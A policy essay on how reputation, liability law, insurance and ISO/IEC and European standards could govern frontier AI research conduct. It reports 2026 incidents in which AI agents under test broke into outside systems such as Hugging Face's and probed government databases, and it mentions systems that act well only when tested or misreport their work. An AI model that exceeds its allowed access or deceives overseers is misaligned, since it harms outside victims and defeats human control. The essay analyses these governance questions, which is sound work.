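These companies have exposed their research to public judgement mainly by publishing safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In a framework, a company says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. This helps with the first condition because it gives outsiders a specific promise to compare with the company's conduct. But for work inside the company, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

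After a group of companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* describes its purpose as facilitating discussion and action on AI safety. A forum is a sensible place for companies to agree on common practice, and it could draft a standard for them. But discussion was also a large part of Responsible Care, whose association held thousands of meetings a year, whereas INPO's members let outsiders in to check on them.

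A company can weaken a safety promise after publishing it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised that policy and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

The promise was public, specific and known to be Anthropic's, so reputation had nearly every advantage in enforcing it. Breaking it quietly might have been embarrassing, but Anthropic could rewrite it openly, and evidently preferred any embarrassment from doing so to the prospect of stopping while rivals continued. Laboratories face this prisoner's dilemma over any burdensome rule for safe research. Writing the promise down may at least have mattered, since otherwise nobody outside the company could have seen Anthropic withdraw it.

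### The incidents of 2026

Later that year, several developers lost control of AI agents during training and testing, and the public learned an unusual amount about research it normally never sees.

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

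Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, first in April. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the total eventually reached four cases and that Meta also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its intended environment. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered never noticed. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

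More incidents came to light in September. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter article, OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, and had posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. OpenAI then paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government sites, while Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to a separate incident in a training run on 20 September.

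These cases show that concern for reputation can affect unreleased research, at least once the research harms somebody outside the company. The companies published accounts of what had gone wrong and gave up weeks of work. It is hard to say how much of this they did to protect their reputations. A company whose agents escape its control has practical reasons to stop, and it may also fear negligence claims or an investigation. Public opinion was unfavourable. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* cites a September Reuters/Ipsos survey in which three-quarters of Americans said AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage.

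Who found out first matters more. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observes that virtually all the cases came to light after the fact. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was the victim and noticed the incident. Where the victim noticed nothing, the public depended on the developer to disclose the incident. A developer that looks hard for such incidents and reports them will therefore appear worse than one that does neither, so concern for reputation can discourage the disclosure it depends on. INPO responded to this problem by keeping its reports confidential and showing them to people with the power to act.

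If the same agents had done something equally dangerous inside a well-sealed test environment, there would have been no victim and probably no news. Poor research methods are even less visible. A badly designed experiment on human oversight may mislead other researchers for years without causing a visible incident such as a computer break-in.

The incidents also did not produce a standard by themselves. Each company decided what to pause, for how long, and what would justify starting again. A common standard would have to settle those questions for every developer before the next incident.

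### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal sets out in detail:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company must make sure that its models do not break into technical systems.
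- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

The words "during training" extend the accord to models that never leave the laboratory. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they do, they could produce the kind of standard for research conduct that Cihon thought would need outside intervention, though a president had to bring them together first.

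The accord is not very demanding. AI Central argues that every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight, and that several had publicly called for more. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standard for what they must test. PYMNTS adds that companies need not publish the results. If a company chooses what an audit covers and keeps the findings private, outsiders would learn little more from it than from the annual reports that chemical companies once wrote about themselves.

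The published text of the accord's third layer calls only for an independent assessment, but Sanger reads the accord as also placing outside experts inside the companies, where they could blow the whistle. That arrangement resembles a separate commitment that Anthropic made earlier in September, and that OpenAI promised to match, to let outside evaluators work within the company. Such evaluators could be the closest thing in AI to INPO's inspectors if they could report their findings to someone with power over the developer. According to The News International, Representative Ro Khanna wanted the accord's auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

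Competition law might limit what the companies can do together. King and Lenox noted that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks AI companies can do more safety work together than the current debate suggests. Agreeing on a method for testing models seems much easier to defend than jointly punishing a competitor.

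### Can a regulator enforce a public promise?

The accord has no penalties of its own, and Trump called it "morally binding". But in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Londono (2026) argues that the companies' public promises allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to punish any company that breaks them. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that says it has independent audits when it doesn't may be deceiving its customers.

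The law firm Kelley Drye made much the same argument about the 2023 pledges in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. It pointed out that the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, which are notoriously vague, although most of its privacy cases ended in settlements. Vagueness is therefore not a complete defence, but courts have tested the approach less often than the number of cases suggests.

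It is hard to tell what would count as a breach of the accord. A former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies over foreign investment makes this objection in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The accord says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, wording the official calls unfalsifiable. It uses "will" only in the promise to hold meetings.

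That reading is slightly too harsh, because the text also says of the controls and audits that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory with no external auditor would have trouble defending that statement to the FTC. But the accord doesn't rule out an audit in which a firm spends only two days reading the signatory's safety documents and interviewing three employees. The FTC could enforce the existence of an audit much more easily than its quality, which a written standard for auditors would provide.

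This kind of enforcement could help with the problem of observation, since the FTC can demand documents and testimony that the public would never see. But if specific promises carry much more legal risk than vague ones, a cautious company may prefer to make vague promises, or to withdraw a specific one before it becomes inconvenient.

By the end of October, most of the visible activity had come from the government. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 30 October, describes no meeting of the signatories, no new audit and no draft standard. The companies had signed only a month earlier, so it would be unfair to conclude that they have ignored their promise. The summary also describes an FTC investigation of several AI companies, which AI Central says had begun weeks before the accord. AI Central also reports that the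 FTC planned to compel testimony from METR, the non-profit that had examined several of the incidents. Developers may become less open with outside evaluators if investigators are expected to demand what the evaluators learn, much as INPO feared that publicity would make utilities less candid.

The White House had also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which Baker Botts says was holding its first meeting that week. Its task is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing.

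## Does liability law reach research that is never sold?

Liability, a company's legal responsibility to pay for harm it causes, is the last of the three private pressures that Cihon mentions. A person can sue a company without ever having bought anything from it.

### How a court decides what care was reasonable

Many accident claims between strangers rest on negligence. The plaintiff, the person suing, must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm. No statute lists every precaution a business should take, so the court must often decide what reasonable care required.

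The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while nobody was aboard to look after it. Hand compared the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Suppose a laboratory wants to test an AI agent's hacking ability. Isolating the computers costs $200,000 and removes a 1 in 100 chance that the agent escapes and does $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $500,000, so under the formula the laboratory should isolate the computers.

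Courts rarely have such exact figures. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, in practice, courts judge negligence by comparing a defendant's behaviour with best practice in its industry. A published standard is useful evidence of best practice, so following it gives a defendant a fairly good defence, and ignoring it makes a defence harder. Firms therefore have a reason to follow a recognised standard, and the industry has a reason to write one before a court decides the matter itself.

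However, an industry can't avoid liability simply by agreeing to do very little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather forecasts. Most tug operators didn't supply radios, but the court still held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, and the same applies to a voluntary standard. If AI developers agreed on a very weak checklist for dangerous experiments, a court could still find that reasonable care required more.

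The tug owners lost partly because radios were cheap and already on sale. A court is much less likely to blame a laboratory for not using an oversight technique that nobody has invented.

### Products and strangers

Product liability law can make a seller pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, but it generally requires that someone has sold or supplied the product. Plaintiffs have begun to use it against AI companies. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff describes a federal lawsuit that treats OpenAI's systems as defectively designed products. Such a claim would have little basis if the model had never left the laboratory.

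A negligence claim doesn't require a sale. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Uber wasn't selling the car, and Herzberg wasn't its customer. Uber settled with members of her family within weeks, so no court ruled on the company's liability. In 2019, Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed a consortium with the engineering association SAE, and its first guidance covered how to select, train and supervise the people who sit in test vehicles. This standard for research conduct didn't depend on demand from car buyers. Fear of lawsuits was probably only one motive, since the companies also needed permission to keep testing on public roads.

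Trout gives the example of an AI model that escapes during testing and commits computer crimes. This is a "non-product accident", meaning that the victims are not customers. Trout reviews the economic literature and finds that liability does more to prevent these accidents than to prevent product accidents, because customers already put some pressure on the makers of unsafe products.

Cihon's claim about transaction distance needs qualifying, because liability depends on how close an activity comes to injuring someone. A risky training run can injure a stranger even if the developer never sells the model. Poor research methods seldom injure anyone who could sue, so liability can support standards for research conduct much better than standards for research methods.

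### What European law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

A company can defend itself by showing that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service includes its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even without a sale. A plaintiff might argue that this covers internal deployment, but the argument would be much harder to make about an experiment. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent damaged its servers.

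A company can also avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance alone. Published safety research should make the defence harder to use, because it adds to what a developer could have known.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more relevant to unsold systems because it dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone harmed by an AI experiment in Europe must still rely largely on national negligence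 or fault rules.

### A lawsuit over an AI test

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents soon led to a lawsuit, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, CNBC described it as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

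LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company broke the state's anti-hacking law. It says OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST also accuses the company of failing to supervise the agents carefully after disabling these safeguards. This sounds much like an accusation of negligence, but LASST is not suing for negligence, so the court could decide the case without saying what reasonable care in AI testing requires.

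LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission and, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, require changes to what LASST considers unsafe development practices. An order with specific requirements could work like a research-conduct standard for one company. But LASST first has to show that it has the right to sue. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

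LASST cites AB 316, a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The law covers companies that develop, modify or use AI, so it doesn't depend on a sale. A defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would be a more direct test, because the company was the victim and OpenAI has published an account of what happened. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the costs of a break-in may fall into that category. Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's case, and Business Today reports that OpenAI worked with the company to resolve the breach. If companies in the same industry prefer to settle problems privately, even a well-documented accident may never lead to a ruling on reasonable care.

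### What a victim has to prove

Secrecy makes negligence especially hard to prove against a laboratory. Some organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026 never noticed, and nobody can sue over an intrusion they don't know about. A victim who does notice must trace the intrusion to a particular developer and show that a precaution the developer failed to take would have prevented it. The best evidence is usually in the developer's records, which a plaintiff can normally demand only after starting a lawsuit.

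A required log of each dangerous experiment would help with this, but it could also help a plaintiff win, so a developer worried about lawsuits may prefer to keep fewer records. Trout warns that liability insurers sometimes make the problem worse by helping clients hide damaging information or complete compliance checklists that do little to prevent harm.

Causation is even harder to establish when research causes harm through other companies. For example, one laboratory's rapid progress might lead its rivals to cut their own safety tests. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) that holding the first laboratory liable for the effects of that race would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

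### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Victims can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is:

$5 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $500 million

If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would leave society $300 million better off but the developer $100 million worse off, so the developer has a financial reason to refuse even if the courts work perfectly. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

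The real problem could be worse, because victims cannot be paid directly out of a company's market value. Much of an AI start-up's value lies in its software, its staff and its investors' hopes. After a disaster, staff may leave and investors will probably lose hope.

Trout nevertheless doubts that limited assets are the main problem for the largest AI companies. Trout considered whether companies could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it, while many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money from investors. Trout thinks the race for market share does more to weaken safety. A start-up that is losing money may fear falling behind its competitors much more than a rare lawsuit.

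Asset limits matter mainly for the very largest disasters. In the example, a company worth $1 trillion could pay damages of $20 billion in full but only a fifth of $5 trillion. Ordinary insurance does little to close that gap, since adding $20 billion of cover would raise victims' expected compensation from $100 million to $102 million.

### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay in advance for the risk of accidents too large to compensate. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would also have courts award them after a near miss, meaning an accident small enough to compensate but connected with the risk of one that is too large.

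Suppose the same training run also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. The larger disaster involves $400 million of expected harm that the developer would never pay for. To charge the developer for it through the smaller accident, a court would need to award:

$400 million ÷ (1/100) = $40 billion

The prospect of this award exposes the developer to the full $500 million of expected harm from the larger disaster, so the $200 million precaution becomes worth buying. This simplified example shows why a modest accident could lead to an enormous award.

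The award in this example is 800 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Reasonable experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and putting the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would cut the award from $40 billion to $4 billion.

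Some disasters may also give no warning. Weil accepts in his LawAI post that punitive damages work poorly against risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes his argument, he concedes that companies might work to eliminate the near misses without doing much about the disaster itself. He would therefore base the award heavily on whether precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but the court would have to estimate another difficult quantity.

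Other lawyers would give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. According to an event notice from Harvard College (2026), he would combine punitive damages with insurance requirements and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless.

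Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove that a laboratory's precautions were unreasonable, and the laboratory could no longer defend itself by showing that it had followed a standard. The laboratory would still have a reason to prevent accidents, but it would have less reason to adopt a written standard unless its insurer required one.

### Insurers as private standard-setters

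An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect clients, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover anyone who doesn't follow a particular practice. These measures can make a voluntary rule almost compulsory. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, gives the example of cyber insurers that require multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone as well as a password. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases its premiums partly on the results.

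Insurance can also make clients less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout's survey suggests that insurers are more likely to overcome this problem when they cover large, rare accidents at a few big companies. In studies of environmental insurance, cover for catastrophic pollution seems to have reduced harm, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it. Frontier AI is a fairly promising case because it has few developers and its accidents could be large. But existing policies usually exclude failures of critical infrastructure and limit what the insurer pays for each claim, so insurers have little money at stake in an AI catastrophe.

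Larger insurance policies would still not pay for all the safety research that is needed. Exploratory research is expensive at the start and largely a public good, and liability gives a laboratory no reward for preventing accidents at other companies. Insurers have a similar problem. If one pays for research that makes its clients safer, a rival that did not pay for it can offer those clients lower premiums.

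A single insurer for the whole industry would keep more of the benefit. But under negligence law, it might not want to discover a better precaution. An affordable new precaution can change what courts expect of everyone, as radios did in *The T.J. Hooper*, and clients that failed to adopt it could lose more lawsuits. Trout thinks such an insurer would help careless companies reach the existing standard but might have little interest in raising it. Strict liability largely removes this problem, because the insurer pays for accidents whatever the standard.

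Trout proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. The policy could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge the parent company. Trout considers a broader requirement with a limit of about $100 million much less useful, because insurers could spread small policies over many companies and wait to learn the risks from accidents.

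Insurers are unlikely to offer the larger policies unprompted. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Policies much above $500 million might not be available.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Frontier developers would pay into it, elect its board and perhaps lend it engineers. Since every member would benefit from fewer accidents, the mutual could fund safety research that no member would pay for alone, and make safe testing a condition of cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a similar mutual in the nuclear industry, requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. If AI developers failed to agree, Trout would have the government require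 insurers to form a joint pool to provide the cover.

Such an insurer would probably support research on controlling untrustworthy agents and testing for dangerous abilities, and possibly on interpretability. All of this could contribute to oversight standards. Trout does not expect the insurer to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its members' existing products.

The nuclear precedent also offers limited reassurance. US operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island but formed their mutual only after the accident. An AI insurer would have hardly any past disasters from which to calculate premiums, an objection Schwarcz and Wolff base on the experience of cyber insurance. Trout replies that an insurer could still set premiums by a company's size and activities, and require specific precautions. That would probably give developers some reason to be careful,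 but the insurer would need to know which precautions work before it could write a good standard.

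## What do the standards organisations cover, and what do they leave out?

An insurer that wanted a ready-made list of precautions would probably look first to the formal standards organisations, which have quickly written a lot about AI. According to ISO, SC 42, the AI subcommittee it runs jointly with IEC, had published six documents by December 2020 and was working on 22 more. ISO's project list of June 2026 showed just over 40 published and nearly 50 in progress. Many of the documents cover vocabulary, data quality or bias, but some cover robustness and human control.

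### What has changed since 2019

Cihon made a similar inventory in January 2019, sorting 17 AI standards and certification programmes into four categories. Fifteen came from IEEE, which had concentrated on ethical concerns such as privacy and bias. The other two, from SC 42, were a vocabulary and a framework for describing machine-learning systems. None of the 17 set rules for safe research.

But his table left out technical reports, and SC 42 was already drafting one on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. A formal committee was therefore working on a topic from safety research years before the EU had an AI law.

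That report came out in 2021 as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and SC 42 has since added a full standard on proving robustness mathematically. By June 2026, national members had voted on a third part, which covers statistical methods. SC 42 has also published TR 5469 on functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working, such as a sensor that stops a robot arm when someone steps too close. Three documents numbered TS 22440 will add requirements, guidance and examples. Guidance on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105, had reached its final draft.

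Outside SC 42, IEEE (2024) has published its standard 7009 on fail-safe design, which was still a project when Cihon wrote. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* reports that the two bodies adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026.

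The table sorts these documents by what they mainly govern. The ISO/IEC entries show each document's status as of June 2026, and the unfinished texts may still change.

| Document | Status | Product | Company process | Research method | Research conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Published | | Yes | | |
| EN 18286, quality management for the AI Act | Adopted | | Yes | | |
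| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety | Published | Yes | | | |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, functional safety (three parts) | Committee draft | Yes | | | |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Published | Yes | | | |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | Final draft | Yes | Yes | | |
| IEEE 7009, fail-safe design | Published | Yes | | | |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 and 24029-2, robustness of neural networks | Published | | | Yes | |
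| ISO/IEC 24029-3, statistical methods for robustness | Draft, vote closed | | | Yes | |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Just begun | | | Yes | |

The research conduct column is empty. A company can choose to include its experiments in an ISO 42001 management system, but none of these documents sets rules for deciding which training runs are dangerous or what precautions they need. Cihon wrote in 2019 that standards for fundamental research were unprecedented, and that still seems true for AI.

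The research method column has entries for robustness and red teaming but none for oversight research. No project on SC 42's list specifically covers experiments on whether people can supervise a system more capable than themselves. ISO/IEC 42102, a draft framework for characterising AI systems' methods and capabilities, is the closest to Cihon's proposed standard for measuring AI capabilities. National members were voting on the draft in June 2026.

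This pattern fits the claim about transaction distance fairly well. Even the robustness texts fit, since a developer would mostly use them on a network it intends to sell or deploy. The empty column is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because it would also be empty if the science were too young to standardise.

### Proving that a neural network is robust

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove a statement about a system instead of testing examples. ISO/IEC (2023) gives the example of a network that labels a picture as a car. Testing every single-pixel change to see whether it alters the label is hardly practical. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million values, so about 168 billion images differ from the original in exactly one pixel. The aim of a formal method is to settle for all of them at once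 whether the label could change.

The developer first writes a mathematical model of the network and then states the requirement that the network should meet. A software tool checks one against the other and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The requirement might be that the network still recognises the car when someone rotates the picture by up to five degrees:

f(R(x, θ)) = "car" for every θ from −5° to 5°

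Here *x* is the original picture, *R*(*x*, θ) is the same picture rotated by the angle θ, and *f* is the network's choice of label. This is a local property, so a proof for one picture does not cover any other picture. A global property would hold for every possible input. Such a property is easier to write for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs have a plain meaning such as height or speed, than for a system that receives raw pixels.

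The standard largely requires precision. A developer must use clearly defined attributes to describe the network's domain, the inputs it is supposed to handle. For a face recognition system, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70 per cent of the face in view. To prove that the network copes with noisy inputs, the developer must also state a stability property, which expresses how far the output stays the same as the inputs vary.

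These methods suit an image classifier or a self-driving car's cameras much better than an AI agent. The standard covers networks that process language, and a developer can limit the domain by setting a maximum sentence length. But an agent asked to repair a program could respond acceptably in thousands of ways, so its response is harder to check than whether a label has changed. Someone would have to define a harmful response mathematically before a tool could prove that the agent never gives one. ISO/IEC also acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale and that their use on neural networks is still an active field of research.

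Nor does the method automatically make results comparable, because two teams could both follow the standard and still choose different images and angles.

### Keeping a system under control

The closest published text to oversight research is TS 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. The controller may be a person or another external agent, which could itself be a machine. Two conditions have to hold:

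- The system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act.
- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

A state here is a stage of operation, such as "training" or "running at high speed". ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose states that last long enough to test and that qualified people can observe, for example through logs. A safe state neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and a state that people are uncertain about counts as unsafe. A system is out of control when it can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, perhaps because of a failed connection or a security problem.

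ISO/IEC treats safety as separate from working correctly. If an AI system wrongly predicts that a customer will not repay a loan and blocks the application, it has failed at its task, but ISO/IEC does not consider that enough to put it in an unsafe state. This distinction is sensible for an engineer who needs to know when to shut a system down, but the customer might still consider the system unsafe.

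These ideas could apply inside a laboratory, because TS 8200 covers the whole life of an AI system, whether or not the system is sold. In July, for example, OpenAI traced an attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The company evidently did not have a good enough view of what its agents were doing, so the first condition failed, whether or not the agents would have stopped when told to.

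TS 8200 is less useful for the hardest part of oversight research. ISO/IEC accepts that not all of a deep-learning model's outputs can be determined in advance, so the model may have states that nobody has identified. But the framework assumes that the controller can learn the system's state from its signals, logs or behaviour. Oversight researchers also have to consider systems that behave well only when they detect a test, or that give a false account of their work. A controller misled in this way may not know when to press a stop button, even though the button meets the second condition.

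IEEE 7009 has a similar practical focus. According to IEEE, it provides methods and tools for building and using mechanisms that make autonomous systems fail safely. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, a paper on its development, attributes failures to harsh environments, a system's poor model of its surroundings, and worn components, which are the problems of a drone or a robot. The 2017 project plan that Cihon quoted also included clear procedures for certifying that a system can fail safely, but IEEE's summary of the published standard does not mention certification.

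### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard starts as a proposal for a new project. Once members approve it, a group of experts writes a working draft, which becomes a committee draft for national members to comment on. For a full international standard, members then vote on a draft international standard and usually vote again on a final draft. The vote on the draft of 24029-2 lasted 12 weeks, from July to October 2022, and ISO/IEC published the standard in August 2023.

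Standards of this kind take 18, 24 or 36 months, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi based on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. IEEE 7009 took just over seven years, from the project's approval in June 2017 to publication in July 2024. By then, the systems that most worried safety researchers were language models.

ISO and IEC have several lighter forms for subjects that are not ready for a full standard:

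- A technical report (TR) collects information, such as a survey of existing methods, and contains no requirements.
- A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but its subject is still developing or lacks the agreement needed for a full standard.
- A publicly available specification (PAS) offers a quicker route. Under the procedure that Roberts and Ziosi describe, an outside organisation writes the specification itself and submits it for approval.

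A lighter form can still be slow. TS 8200 entered the programme in August 2021, and the vote on its final draft ran from December 2023 to February 2024, according to ISO/IEC (2024). It came out in April 2024, 32 months after it began, and ChatGPT was released during that time.

Research benefits more from a committee's ability to start with little agreement and add to it. SC 42 published a survey of robustness methods in 2021 and a standard for one family of those methods in 2023. It is following a report on functional safety with a specification that contains requirements. Oversight research could start the same way, with a technical report that describes the main kinds of experiment and what each one measures, without requiring agreement on which is best.

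### Europe's late standards

Unlike most committees, JTC 21 had a regulator waiting for its work. The European Commission asked for the standards, which companies can use to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) explains. CEN and CENELEC still missed a drafting deadline in autumn 2025 and were then aiming for the end of 2026, according to *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

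Adam Leon Smith's newsletter gives several reasons. The committee, JTC 21, had many complicated texts to write, limited resources and a tight schedule. It was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which slowed consensus. Some of the AI Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO's texts.

A European draft standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the vote for drafts with a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that these drafts would go straight to publication, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately.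 CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The quality management standard was the first test of the faster procedure, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it less than nine months after announcing the change. But adoption alone does not give companies a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each text against the law before submitting it for citation in the Official Journal.

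Supporters of a standard for research conduct can take some encouragement from JTC 21, because a legal request started its work and brought in many participants. But a legal request can't create technical agreement. JTC 21 struggled to write rules for systems that companies sell in Europe, and a committee on dangerous experiments would have much less existing practice to draw on.

### Who takes part and who pays

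SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But taking part is expensive, and experts or their employers generally pay for the time. Another interviewee thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, which would be nearly 400 hours for an academic spending five hours a week. Civil society groups, small companies and countries in the Global South are underrepresented, and delegates from the Global South often abstain.

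ISO and IEC also charge for most of what they publish. A robotics company can easily afford the price, but safety researchers are used to reading each other's papers for free.

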